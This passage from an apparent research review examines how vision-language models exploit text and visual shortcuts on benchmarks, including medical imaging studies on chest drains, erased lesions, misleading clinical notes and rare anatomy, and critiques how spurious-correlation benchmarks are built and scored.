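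Asadi and colleagues propose a clean-up procedure called B-Clean. Every model in a comparison first answers the benchmark questions without images. The procedure then deletes each question that at least one model answered correctly, and the models answer the remaining questions with images. An optional step also removes questions that a specially trained text-only model can answer.

B-Clean removed 75.3% of MMMU-Pro, 74.3% of MedXpertQA-MM and 77.0% of MicroVQA when the candidate models were GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. Many of the removed questions may be good ones that a model happened to guess. If three models each chose at random among four options, at least one would be right on 58% of the questions. Ahmed and colleagues applied the same rule to their five models, and it flagged 61% of the multiple-choice questions, fewer than the 70% it would have flagged if the models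 had guessed at random. The share of questions removed is therefore a poor estimate of how many have a text-only shortcut.

The scores on the remaining questions also need careful interpretation. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 76.0% to 67.1% on MMMU-Pro, but from 61.5% to 15.4% on MicroVQA, which is less than the 20% expected from guessing among five options. The selection of questions explains part of this, as with GPT-4o's errors in SpuriVerse. B-Clean removes every question that GPT-5.1 answered correctly from the text alone, so the remaining questions include many where the text leads it to a wrong answer. Asadi and colleagues say that the scores are only suitable for comparing the models used in the cleaning.

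### Training on the test set

Brown and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers train a model on the test set before releasing the benchmark, although training on test data is normally forbidden. They split the test questions into five parts, train a text-only language model (Qwen2-7B) on the questions and answers in four of them, and test it on the fifth. They repeat this for each part, so every question is answered by a model that wasn't trained on it. The model's improvement over its score before training measures what it learned from patterns in the text. The table gives its average scores. For multiple-choice questions, the score is the probability, in percent, that the model gave to the right option.

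| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

Before training, the model's score without images was about the same on VSI-Bench as on MMStar, a benchmark whose designers selected questions that need the image. Based on an ordinary test without images, the two benchmarks would have seemed equally dependent on the image. On MMMU, the model learned almost nothing, yet GPT-4o answers 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the image, so GPT-4o's success must come mostly from knowledge. A stronger model might find patterns that the trained model missed.

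Developers don't need access to the test set to benefit from such patterns. Brown and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B on 10,000 new questions about other rooms, made with VSI-Bench's templates. Its score rose from 36.7 to 57.1 with the videos and from 25.9 to 44.7 without them. The advantage of having the video grew by only 1.6 points, so someone who saw only the 20.4-point gain with video would probably overestimate how much better the model had become at judging space.

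Brown and colleagues then used hand-written filters to remove 54% of VSI-Bench's questions, such as those about objects close to the average size for their type. The fine-tuned model's score fell to 32.0 without videos and to 48.7 with them. The gap between the two scores grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points, whereas removing the same number of questions at random left it unchanged on average. B-Clean has no comparison with random removal. The filters also changed the mix of questions, removing 85.7% of one type and 2.3% of another, so the original and filtered scores aren't directly comparable.

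Designers can also prevent the problem by keeping the text constant. In TopoPerception, Zhou and colleagues ask the same question with the same five options about every picture, so a model cannot work out the right answer from the text. The pictures are computer-generated patterns that differ in how their parts connect. On the easiest level, seven models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored between 12% and 33%. Only three of the options are ever correct, and a model that always chose the same one of those three would score 33%. Because the question never changes, the test covers only one narrow skill.

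### Do models ignore the images they are given?

A high score without the image shows that a model can answer the questions using a shortcut, but not that it uses the shortcut when it has the image. A person can estimate a refrigerator's height from experience and still measure it when asked to. NDTV missed this distinction when it reported that models reading X-rays "may not actually be looking at the images". Asadi and colleagues say they do not claim that models never use images.

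Training does leave room for ignoring them. Ahmed and colleagues compare the best possible model with the best one that uses only the question. The difference in their training loss, the error that training tries to minimise, is

loss(question only) − loss(question and image) = I(A; V | Q)

The right-hand side is the information that the image V adds about the answer A once the question Q is known. When the question nearly determines the answer, this is close to zero, and training does little to make the model use the image. For scanned documents it is large, so a model that ignored them would have a much higher training loss. Ordinary training data also contain no missing or mismatched images, so a model never learns how to respond to them. Its answers to such inputs are therefore weak evidence about how it handles normal ones.

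The scores after B-Clean are better evidence of image use. GPT-5.1 scored 67.1% and Gemini 3 Pro 72.8% when given the images for the MMMU-Pro questions that no model had answered correctly without them. Lucky guesses on a second attempt could not produce such scores, so both models must have used the images. The three models' scores of 15% to 23% on MicroVQA do not show this.

Ahmed and colleagues tested the question more directly by giving models the wrong picture. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered as if the picture supported the question in 73.9% of cases when the picture was black, 37.5% when it was a wrong one from the same field, and 23.7% when it came from another field. A model that ignored pictures would have had the same rate for all three, so Qwen's answers clearly depend on the picture, though it often fails to detect that a similar-looking X-ray or document is the wrong one.

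Further training can make this worse. When Ahmed and colleagues fine-tuned the model only on questions with the right picture, its accuracy on them rose from 49.0% to 56.2%, but the share of black or wrong pictures it accepted rose from 44.7% to 96.4%. Adding black and wrong pictures to the training, with a refusal as the correct response, reduced that share to between 2.9% and 18.1% in all 15 model versions they trained. But Qwen2.5-VL-7B then declined an average of 14.8% of questions that had the right picture, up from 2.6%.

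In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of the shortcut inside two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, while the image was present. They labelled an answer "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and "non-mirage-like" if the model said without the image that it could not tell. To keep the subject matter from revealing the label, they rephrased each question four times and looked for pairs of answers about the same image with different labels. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the label from the model's internal activations.

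The probes were right 72% of the time for Ovis and 61% for Qwen, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier that saw only the words of the answers reached 65% and 52%. The activations therefore contain a little information about the label that the wording does not. Ben-Levi and colleagues found no such signal in the vision encoder or the connector.

The best probes, at 92% and 77%, used the difference between the activations with and without the image. This result is less informative than it looks because the label already depends on how similar the two answers are, and similar answers tend to produce similar activations.

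The labels are also only a proxy for whether a model ignored the image. A model may use an X-ray and still give the answer it would have guessed without it, and that answer would count as mirage-like. Ben-Levi and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are heuristic and their findings correlational.

They suggest that the label covers two different processes: answering from the text alone, and forming a false internal picture and answering from that. Their main evidence is that the probes worked best on VQA-RAD, whose short questions give few clues to the answer. On that benchmark, Ovis assigned the correct answer a lower probability on average when given the actual question than when given only "What is the answer?", whereas on MMMU-Pro the actual question raised the probability. But the label being easier to predict on VQA-RAD is not evidence that the model formed a false picture, and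 the probes did not detect one directly. To test the idea, researchers would have to alter the activations that the probes rely on and check whether the model's answers then follow the image more closely.

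## Medical images: devices, lesions and wording as shortcuts

A collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, occurs when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. X-rays taken afterwards show the drain, and many are labelled "pneumothorax". The drain therefore predicts the label, but only because a doctor has already made the diagnosis. A model that relies on drains will do worst on patients who don't have one yet, who would benefit most from an automatic warning.

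### Chest drains and other devices

The link between chest drains and a pneumothorax diagnosis can be very strong. In the test set of *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays for detection of missed pneumothorax* (2020), 156 of the 195 pneumothorax cases had drains. Image classifiers learned this link years ago. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, cite a classifier with an AUROC of 0.940 on X-rays with drains and 0.770 on those without. AUROC is the probability that a model scores a random image with the disease higher than a random image without it, so guessing would give 0.5. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reported 0.85 with drains and 0.77 without for another classifier. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025), all but one of the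 CLIP-type models trained on X-rays and reports also detected pneumothorax better when there was a drain.

Pedersen and colleagues found a much smaller gap when they trained simple classifiers on the vision encoder of one such model, MedCLIP: 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. But this small gap doesn't rule out reliance on drains, because they also divided the X-rays without pneumothorax by whether they showed a drain. Every image in the "drain" group is therefore supposed to show one, so the presence of a drain can't help a classifier detect pneumothorax within that group. The drain labels were also unreliable. Of five images they inspected, three showed a drain despite the label "no drain".

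These studies all started with a suspected cue. Visual concept ranking starts with thousands of ordinary words and looks for those that matter to a model. Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, describe four steps:

1. A CLIP model scores how well each image matches each word.
2. The model under test processes the same images, and the researchers record its internal activations just before it answers. For each word, a linear regression finds the direction in which the activations change as the word's score rises.
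3. The researchers calculate how much a small step in that direction would change the log-probability of an answer such as "abnormal".
4. They repeat the procedure on resampled images and keep the words whose effect differs consistently from zero.

The importance of word k is the average effect over N images,

ψ_k = (1/N) Σ_i ∇S(a_i) · v_k

where a_i stands for the activations for image i, S for the log-probability of the answer, and v_k for the word's direction, scaled to length one. A cue that merely accompanies the right answer in the test images should get a low score if the model makes no use of it. To check this, Janizek and colleagues trained models on simple shapes with a feature that counted against a label, then used test images in which the same feature went along with that label. Their method gave the correct direction of the effect 92% of the time, compared with 18% for a method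 based only on correlations between words and answers. It did not work for features such as left and right.

They then applied the method to OpenFlamingo-4B, an open general-purpose model from 2023, using 400 chest X-rays, half of them normal. One of the top concepts for "abnormal" was "wiring", and the X-rays that matched it best showed pacemaker wires and heart monitor leads. Like drains, these devices show that a doctor already considered the patient ill. However, Janizek and colleagues report no test in which they added or removed the wires, and a pacemaker arguably makes a chest X-ray abnormal.

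Janizek and colleagues did run such a test for skin cancer, where the words "tattoo" and "purpura" (a purple rash) ranked highly because they matched the purple ink dermatologists use to mark spots for biopsy. When the researchers added purple dots to generated pictures of healthy skin, a smaller OpenFlamingo model became more likely to answer "malignant". Adding example cases to the prompt removed the effect for light skin but not for dark skin. The method requires access to a model's internals, so outsiders cannot apply it to most commercial systems.

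### Erasing the lesion

A more direct test of whether a model relies on visible disease is to remove the disease and leave the rest of the image unchanged. Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) did this in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*. They used 219 images in which experts had outlined a lesion: colonoscopy pictures, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound images, and MRI and CT scans. The inpainting program LaMa filled in the outlined area and a five-pixel margin around it to match the surroundings. Nine commercial models then answered a yes/no question such as "Is there a polyp in this image?"

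Inpainting changes two things at once, because it removes the lesion and also leaves an artificial patch. A model could answer "no" because the patch looks odd. The researchers therefore made a control edit of each image, in which LaMa filled an area of the same shape elsewhere and left the lesion intact. They compared the two with what they call the evidence sensitivity gap:

gap = p(denied | lesion erased) − p(denied | control edit)

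A model "denies" a lesion if it answers that the finding is absent or refers the case without deciding. Both terms of the gap are 0 for a model that always reports a lesion, and 1 for a model that always denies one or denies one whenever it detects an edit, so the gap is zero in all these cases. It reaches 1 only if the model denies every erased lesion and no intact one.

One of the researchers' training experiments shows why the control is necessary. A small model trained on erased lesions without control edits missed 43.2% of intact lesions when a program not used in training had edited another part of the image. Adding control edits to the training reduced this to 16.0%. A test with only erased images would have counted the model's reaction to editing as a success.

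The table shows results for the nine commercial models. The first three columns are percentages, and the third covers 288 unedited images without a lesion.

| Model | Lesion images correct | Erased lesions still reported | Findings reported in lesion-free images | Evidence sensitivity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.4 | 41.1 | 9.0 | 0.470 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 87.0 | 48.4 | 16.7 | 0.402 |
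| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9 | 51.6 | 26.7 | 0.384 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82.9 | 51.6 | 25.7 | 0.342 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.6 | 52.1 | 23.3 | 0.342 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.3 | 53.9 | 23.6 | 0.329 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 88.8 | 58.9 | 30.9 | 0.324 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.6 | 58.9 | 27.8 | 0.306 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.8 | 61.6 | 27.8 | 0.269 |

The models still reported the lesion in 41% to 62% of the images from which it had been erased. Ordinary accuracy does not reveal this error. Gemini 3.8 Flash was almost as accurate as Gemini 4 Argon on lesion images but reported about 50% more erased lesions. The figures also imply that Gemini 4 Argon said the lesion was absent in about 59% of cases after erasure and about 12% after the control edit, so it did respond to the lesion, but much less often than it should have.

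When the researchers replaced 183 of the images with plain grey ones, none of the models reported a finding and all of them asked for a better image, so the question alone did not produce the false reports. In Asadi and colleagues' tests, models often described missing images, but those prompts did not offer the option of asking for another image.

Something in the erased images must therefore have led the models to report a lesion. The study did not establish whether it was the surrounding tissue, an instrument, or remains of the lesion itself. The researchers also tested three of the models with a warning, solved examples, the highest reasoning setting or the highest image resolution. These models still reported between 37% and 66% of erased lesions.

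#### Did the lesion really disappear?

Inpainting a lesion leaves in place any signs of it elsewhere in the image, such as tissue pushed aside by a brain tumour or the shadow of a breast mass on ultrasound. A radiologist and a gastroenterologist therefore examined a sample of the images without knowing which ones LaMa had edited. They still saw the finding in 16 of 36 erased images, although they also saw a finding in 5 of 36 images that had never contained a lesion.

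On the 20 erased images that the specialists accepted as free of the finding, the nine models reported it 43.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 31.7% to 56.1%), compared with 64.6% on the other 16. In an earlier round with two trainee doctors, the models reported the finding 26% of the time on the ten images in which neither trainee saw it. The overall rates of 41% to 62% therefore include some reasonable answers. The better estimates, 26% and 43%, are still high, but they rest on very few images, and only one specialist has so far judged each type of image.

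The wording of the question also affected the result. Almost half of the questions asked only whether there was "an abnormality", so "yes" was correct if the image showed another problem. When the question named the finding, the models still reported 38% to 54% of the erased lesions.

#### Training on erased lesions

Gurram and colleagues also fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, on erased, control-edited and lesion-free images. The resulting model, MedScope-4B, reported only 9.6% of erased lesions as present and was correct on 84.9% of lesion images, about the same as the commercial models.

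It did less well on images from four new datasets. It was correct on 47.6% of the lesion images, compared with 74.1% for Gemini 4 Argon, and it missed all 48 cases of pneumothorax. Its training data had included few questions about pneumothorax, and the answer to most of them was "absent".

The most realistic test used unedited video. The researchers took 103 pairs of frames from colonoscopy recordings, each pair showing the same patient with a polyp in one frame and none in the other. They calculated the same kind of gap as before, between the frames without a polyp and those with one. MedScope-4B scored 0.243, the same as before fine-tuning, while Gemini 4 Argon scored 0.466. Training on erased lesions had taught MedScope-4B to respond to erasure without making it better at distinguishing real frames with a polyp from those without.

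Real frames were better training data. A later version, also trained on unedited colonoscopy frames and chest X-rays, scored 0.612 on videos from a hospital that had contributed no training data. Gemini 4 Argon scored 0.526 on the same videos, but the difference could be due to chance.

#### Swapping the whole image

In *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026) replaced each image with a similar-looking one that had a different recorded answer. Four small models, all based on Qwen2.5-VL, lost at most 6.5 points of accuracy on medical questions but 48 to 61 points on general ones.

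The low starting point probably explains part of this contrast. In a smaller test on four of the medical benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter version scored only 56.5% with the right images and 43.5% with blank ones, so it had little accuracy to lose. The replacement image may also have come from an item with a different question, in which case the original answer could still be right for the new image.

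Zafar and colleagues then trained the model to change its answer when the image changed. Accuracy rose by 6.7 points, but when they cut each image into small squares and shuffled them, the trained model kept its original answer 70% of the time, up from 52% before training.

### Clues in the wording of exam questions

The language model that outscored radiologists on ReXVQA without seeing an X-ray had trained on 100,000 similar questions. In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for the features of wording that help models without such training. They examined 7,706 multiple-choice questions from six medical datasets, including image quizzes from two medical journals, *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The table shows the average accuracy of 13 open-model configurations when they received all or part of each question.

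| What the model received | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Image, question and options | 62.63 |
| Question and options | 53.96 |
| Image and options | 43.84 |
| Options only | 29.71 |

The models scored less than 9 points higher with the image than with the text alone, but much of that text is legitimate medical evidence rather than flawed wording.

Edited questions give better evidence. Exam writers tend to make the right answer longer and more precise than the wrong ones. "Pneumonia" and "asthma", for example, might appear beside "pneumothorax with displacement of the heart to the left". Wang, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rewrite options to remove such differences while keeping the same correct answer. They then ran 17 model configurations 20 times on each version:

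- Evening out the length and detail of the options lowered accuracy by 6.58 points on 306 questions.
- Removing differences in how the options described places, directions or ranges lowered it by 4.77 points on 101 questions.
- Rewording wrong options that stood out through words such as "always" or "never" lowered it by 3.50 points on another 101.

After the changes in length, models chose the rewritten wrong option 9.47 points more often and the untouched wrong options 2.87 points less often. This shift is consistent with models using length as a cue. But a longer, more specific wrong answer may also be more medically convincing, and this experiment cannot fully separate the two effects.

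Devices rarely revealed the answer in these exams. Among 1,347 candidate cases, Wang, Zhang and colleagues confirmed only nine in which a device or other treatment material did so, with another 48 borderline. A chest tube is often the subject of the question, which makes it a core attribute. Drains could still act as shortcuts in hospital data, where the task and the mix of patients are different.

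The paper also presents MedQA-MM, a set of 1,000 questions from which the researchers removed as many shortcuts as they could. Open models scored 5.21% on it from the text alone and 26.59% with the image. The text-only score is far below chance, which suggests that the selection, like B-Clean's, favoured questions whose text points to a wrong answer. Some of the questions may also be bad, since a problem with the question or its data was the main cause of 29 errors in a sample of 70. The low score with images is therefore weak evidence about how well the models read scans.

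### Misleading notes and earlier X-rays

Along with an image and a question, a model used in a hospital may receive a colleague's draft report or an older X-ray, either of which can be wrong or belong to another patient. *MC-CXR* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2026) tests how such context affects ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. For each of 240 chest X-rays, a radiologist confirmed the main finding and chose a plausible but false alternative. The models picked one of 12 labels, first from the X-ray alone and then with accurate or misleading context.

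The researchers counted how often a model changed an answer it had got right from the X-ray alone. The table gives percentages averaged over the ten models. The last column is the share of changed answers that switched to the false label suggested by the context.

| Added context | Abandoned with accurate context | Abandoned with misleading context | Changed to the suggested label |
|---|---|---|---|
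| Preliminary note | 13.3 | 78.1 | 85.3 |
| Earlier report | 28.1 | 60.9 | 64.7 |
| Reason for the examination | 31.3 | 45.6 | 64.2 |
| Earlier X-ray | 29.2 | 35.7 | 18.0 |
| Arrow on the image | 42.4 | 61.7 | 16.5 |

A misleading note clearly shifted models' answers towards the note's conclusion, but the effect of a misleading X-ray is much less certain. Models changed 35.7% of their correct answers when shown an older X-ray from another patient, but they changed almost as many when the older X-ray came from the same patient, so most of the changes seem to come from adding any second image.

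The models were also poor at the basic task. Their accuracy on the X-ray alone ranged from 8.3%, the rate expected from guessing, to 35.8%. The analysis covers only the correct answers, as few as 20 for the weakest model. Some of these must have been guesses that almost any change to the input could overturn.

For a model that reads X-rays this badly, relying on a note makes sense as long as most notes are right. With accurate notes, average accuracy was 66%. But a model that repeats the note can't independently check it, which matters most when the note is wrong. In a small trial by Lee and colleagues, GPT-5.5 followed misleading text less often when the prompt addressed conflicts between the image and its context.

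### Rare anatomy

Some rare anatomical variants are naturally occurring counterparts to the five-legged dogs of VLMBias. About one person in 500 has a horseshoe kidney, in which the two kidneys have grown together, and some babies are born with six fingers on a hand. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025) introduces AdversarialAnatomyBench, a benchmark with 100 images of such variants and 100 comparable images of typical anatomy. Its questions are simple, such as how many kidneys are visible or which side the tip of the heart is on.

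The 25 models averaged 71% accuracy on typical anatomy and 28% on the variants. Three medical students averaged 91.2% and 83.0%, so the variants were only slightly harder for people with some training.

| Model | Typical (%) | Atypical (%) | Atypical images given the typical answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.9 | 43.9 | 49.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.0 | 40.0 | 50.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 43.9 | 37.0 | 41.2 |
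| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.1 | 26.0 | 69.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.9 | 25.0 | 71.0 |
| Medical students | 91.2 | 83.0 | 11.7 |

For fused kidneys, models answered "two" 96% of the time, and for hands with extra fingers they answered "five" 74% of the time. Since these images are real, traces of editing cannot explain the errors. The score on atypical images alone is a poor measure of skill, because Gemma 3 4B, a small model, ranks fifth of the 25 models on them but fails on most of the typical images.

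Mayer and colleagues tried several remedies, with limited success. Telling models that the image might show rare anatomy improved seven of eight by 4 to 14 points. More reasoning changed accuracy on the variants by at most 4 points in three models. In the Qwen3-VL family, the smallest version scored 25.0% on the variants and the largest 25.9%. All the models date from 2025 or early 2026, so these results don't show how the GPT-6 and Gemini 4 generations would do.

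### From test questions to patient care

In all of these studies, models answered questions about stored images. None of the studies followed patients whose doctors used the answers, so the error rates do not measure how often using the models would lead to missed disease or unnecessary treatment.

One reason is that disease is far more common in test sets than in routine care. In the erasure study, 43% of the cases had a lesion. At that rate, based on Gemini 4 Argon's scores on unedited images, about 88% of its positive reports would be correct. If only 5% of images showed a lesion and its scores stayed the same, about 34% would be correct. This is a rough illustration, because many of the lesion-free images came from different parts of the body than the lesions did.

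A model can also make the right decision after misreading an image, or the wrong one after reading it correctly. Mayer and colleagues wrote a small set of treatment questions for some of their images. On these questions, three models that had previously done much better on typical anatomy did much better on the variants. The models mostly chose the more cautious option, which was right for patients with unusual anatomy and wrong for the others. Their reasoning suggested that they had not become better at recognising unusual organs.

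## What the benchmarks measure, and where they differ

Most of these benchmarks report that models follow misleading cues, but their scores measure different things. The table compares seven designs. The last, MVI-Bench, pairs each normal picture with one that contains something misleading, such as a mirror.

| Benchmark | Images | Source of the cue | Matched case without the cue | Measure | Chance level | Newest model tested |
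|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterAnimal | Wildlife photographs | Backgrounds on which one CLIP model did worst | Other photographs of the same species | Drop in accuracy | 0.1% for CLIP, 5% for LLaVA | LLaVA-1.5 |
| MM-SpuBench | Photographs and sketches that CLIP misclassified | GPT-4's guess, based on CLIP's wrong labels | None | Accuracy | 25% | Qwen3.5-9B |
| SpurLens | COCO and ImageNet photographs | GPT-4's suggestions; the one with the largest gap wins | Other photographs from the same set | Gap in "yes" answers | 0 for a fixed cue, 8 to 11 points for the largest of 16 random gaps on COCO | Qwen3.5-9B |
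| Causal-HalBench | COCO photographs | Objects that share a photograph | Same photograph with one object replaced | Change in accuracy | 0 | Qwen3.5-9B |
| SpuriVerse | Photographs that GPT-4o got wrong, and generated pictures | GPT-4o's explanation, after human review | Generated pictures, used only to select questions | Accuracy | 40.7% | o3 and o4-mini |
| VLMBias | Generated and code-drawn pictures | Well-known facts | Pictures with most of the subject hidden | Accuracy and bias rate | None for counting, 50% for illusions | Seed2.0 Pro |
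| MVI-Bench | Photographs, edited and generated pictures | Human experts | Paired normal picture | Relative drop in accuracy | 25% accuracy, no drop | GPT-5 |

No GPT-6 or Gemini 4 model appears in the last column, although Gurram and colleagues tested several on erased lesions.

Unlike the other benchmarks, VLMBias keeps the cue and changes the core attribute. For example, a five-legged dog is still recognizable as a dog (the cue), but its number of legs (the core attribute) has changed. The unaltered pictures also contain the cue, so only the pictures with most of the dog hidden can serve as a comparison without it.

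### Which categories are spurious correlations?

Three of the benchmarks sort their material into categories. The next table groups the matching categories and shows whether each group meets the definition of a spurious correlation, in which a cue accompanies a particular answer in the training data without making that answer true.

| Kind of attribute | MM-SpuBench | SpuriVerse | MVI-Bench | Meets the definition? |
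|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Background | Contextual cues | – | Yes |
| Accompanying objects | Co-occurring objects | Object co-occurrence | – | Yes |
| Arrangement | – | Spatial relationships | – | Often |
| Surface | Colour; texture and noise | Physical properties | Material confusion | Sometimes |
| Viewing conditions | Orientation; lighting; perspective; relative size | – | Occlusion; illusion | Rarely |
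| Likeness to something else | Shape | Visual resemblance | Resemblance; pictures of objects; mirror reflections | Rarely |
| Prominence | – | Visual predominance | – | No |

Settings and accompanying objects are the clearest examples of spurious cues, and the only ones that CounterAnimal, SpurLens and Causal-HalBench cover. Colour can also be a spurious cue. *MM-SPUBENCH* gives the example of a model that fails to recognise green or brown bananas. Yellow is correlated with "banana" in photographs but doesn't define what a banana is.

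Orientation is different. The same paper describes a model that struggles with faces that are not upright. "Upright" would be a cue for "face" only if it were much more common in pictures of faces than in pictures of other things. But people photograph nearly everything the right way up, so knowing that a picture shows a face hardly changes the probability that it is upright. The model is bad at an unfamiliar view. The same usually goes for lighting and viewing angle, but people often photograph food from above, for example, so that view could become a cue for "plate".

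Resemblance, as with SpuriVerse's mannequin, fails for another reason: shape is usually a core attribute. Whether texture is a spurious cue depends on the question. A woven surface can wrongly suggest a basket, but it is legitimate evidence for what a chair is made of.

A low score on MVI-Bench points mainly to trouble with lookalikes, reflections and hidden parts. None of its six categories concerns an object's usual surroundings, so its scores should not be pooled with SpurLens gaps, which measure a different weakness. SpuriVerse includes both kinds of error.

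### Two models with the same score

Suppose two models each answer 70% of questions correctly when the picture contains a misleading cue. On matched pictures without the cue, model A still scores 70% and model B scores 90%. A benchmark made up only of misleading pictures would give them the same score. But the cue lowers B's score by 20 points and leaves A's unchanged, so only B shows reliance on it. A's errors must have some other cause, such as difficulty with small objects.

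Even A's result does not prove that it is unaffected by the cue. The cue might have caused errors on ten pictures and prevented them on ten others, leaving the average unchanged. Comparing the answers picture by picture would reveal this. Also, with 100 different pictures in each group, the difference between two scores of 70% has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, so A could still have a modest gap.

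Yang and colleagues raise a related objection to MM-SpuBench. They describe it as asking which feature best identifies an object, and argue that a model could answer with a spurious feature while using a core attribute to recognise the object. This objection does not fit the published example very well, because the options include "a footwear object" and "a container for liquids", which describe the object itself. The general point still holds, because the chosen option is not enough to tell what led the model to choose it.

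### How selection lowers scores without any cue

Choosing pictures that one model got wrong makes a test harder for other models too, even if no spurious cue is involved. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, of which 800 are easy and 200 are hard because the picture is blurred. Every model gets 95% of the easy questions and 40% of the hard ones right, for an overall accuracy of 84%. Within each group, the models' errors are unrelated.

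If a benchmark's designers test one model on all the questions and keep only those it gets wrong, they might be left with 40 easy questions and 120 hard ones. A second model that gets about 38 of the easy questions and 48 of the hard ones right would score 54%, 30 points lower than on the full set. Misleading cues would not explain this drop, because neither model in this example has learned any spurious correlations.

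MM-SpuBench applied a strict version of this selection to its ObjectNet questions, keeping only photographs for which CLIP ranked the true class between sixth and tenth. SpuriVerse's original photographs have the same problem because they were all chosen from GPT-4o's errors.

SpurLens and CounterAnimal choose cues or backgrounds because they produce a large gap, which inflates the gap even when there is a matched comparison.

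### MVI-Bench: normal and misleading pairs

*MVI-Bench* has 624 pairs. The two pictures in a pair look alike and come with the same multiple-choice question, but one contains something that makes a wrong option plausible. In one category it is a photograph or painting of an object that a model might take for the real thing. The main measure is

MVI-Sensitivity = |accuracy on normal pictures − accuracy on misleading pictures| / accuracy on normal pictures

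All 18 models were less accurate on the misleading pictures. GPT-5 Chat fell from about 83% to 64%, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 82% to 46%. Reflections were especially hard for small models. On these, InternVL3-2B fell from 87% to 26%, about the same as guessing. People scored 98% on the misleading pictures overall, so the right answers were usually clear to them.

The pairs make these drops more informative than a single score, but the normal pictures are also more likely to have been edited. About 76% of them are edited, typically to remove the misleading element, whereas 81% of the misleading pictures are unedited photographs. Removing an element such as a mirror also leaves less to examine, which may by itself make the normal version easier.

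#### What the filter did to the results

The team began with 789 pairs of pictures and filtered them using two small models, InternVL3-2B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B. It considered a pair too easy if both models answered correctly on both pictures, and kept only a random portion of these easy pairs. This removed 165 pairs, none of which showed a drop in accuracy for either model.

In the published scores for the 624 remaining pairs, Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered 471 normal and 259 misleading pictures correctly, which gives a sensitivity of 45%. Adding back the 165 pairs it got entirely right raises the counts to 636 and 424 and lowers the sensitivity to 33%, assuming the model would give the same answers again. The effect on larger models is unknown, but adding the pairs back would probably lower their sensitivity too, since pairs that are easy for two small models are usually easy for large ones.

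#### Seeing and reasoning

Some of the drop seems to come from weak perception. Giving Qwen2.5-VL-7B a description of each picture written by GPT-4.1 raised its accuracy on the misleading pictures from 46% to 54%, while its own descriptions made no difference. Reasoning had mixed effects. It raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 52% to 63%, but QVQ-72B, an open reasoning model, scored 52%, compared with 58% for its non-reasoning counterpart.

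### Right answers that rest on cues

A model that relies on a spurious cue will often be right, because the cue usually appears with the right answer. Agarwal and colleagues observed, for example, that CLIP can recognise a water ouzel partly from the water around it. Counting errors doesn't detect this reliance when the model answers correctly.

MVI-Bench looks for spurious correlations in the cases, about 4% of the total, where a model got the misleading picture right and the normal one wrong. In the published example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was asked how many books were shown. It correctly answered "2" for the misleading picture, which shows two overlapping books and a receipt, but also answered "2" for the normal picture, which shows one book. The researchers then covered the regions to which the model paid most attention, and its answer changed when the receipt was covered. They conclude that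 the model had merged the two books into one and counted the receipt as the second.

They classify these cases as spurious correlations between visual artefacts and answers. The example shows a right answer reached for a wrong reason, but it fits the definition poorly. Nothing indicates that receipts accompany books in the training data, and the model may simply have mistaken a flat piece of paper for a book. The 4% also needs no special explanation, because about 8% of pairs would show this pattern if Qwen2.5-VL-7B's errors on the two pictures in a pair were unrelated. The evidence for a spurious correlation therefore comes from the masking, which has to be repeated for each case.

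In a controlled experiment, *GridVQA-X* (Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on grids of coloured shapes with questions such as how many red squares are left of the blue circle. In the training pictures, all the red squares were left of the circle, so the model could ignore "left of" and count every red square. It scored 100% on pictures of this kind and 49% on pictures that also had red squares elsewhere. On some questions with two reference objects, it was right only 8% of the time. It still correctly answered every question that did not involve position.

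Belsare and colleagues also trained a second model of the same design on pictures where this shortcut did not work, then tested whether methods that highlight the important parts of an input could distinguish between the two models. MultiViz assigned about 44% of its weight to the relevant objects for both models. MultiSHAP assigned 69% for the model with the shortcut and 62% for the one without it. The study used small models and artificial pictures, and did not include the method that Agarwal and colleagues used on CLIP. Still, a heatmap centred on the right object is weak evidence that a model used the right information about it.

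### When the test has its own spurious correlations

A matched comparison can also go wrong if the two groups of pictures differ in something the designers did not intend to test. Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues found this problem in four photograph collections used to measure gender bias (*Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, ICCV 2025).

A typical test asks whether the person in a photograph is selfish, or could become a nurse, and compares the share of "yes" answers for men and women:

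gap = p(yes | man) − p(yes | woman)

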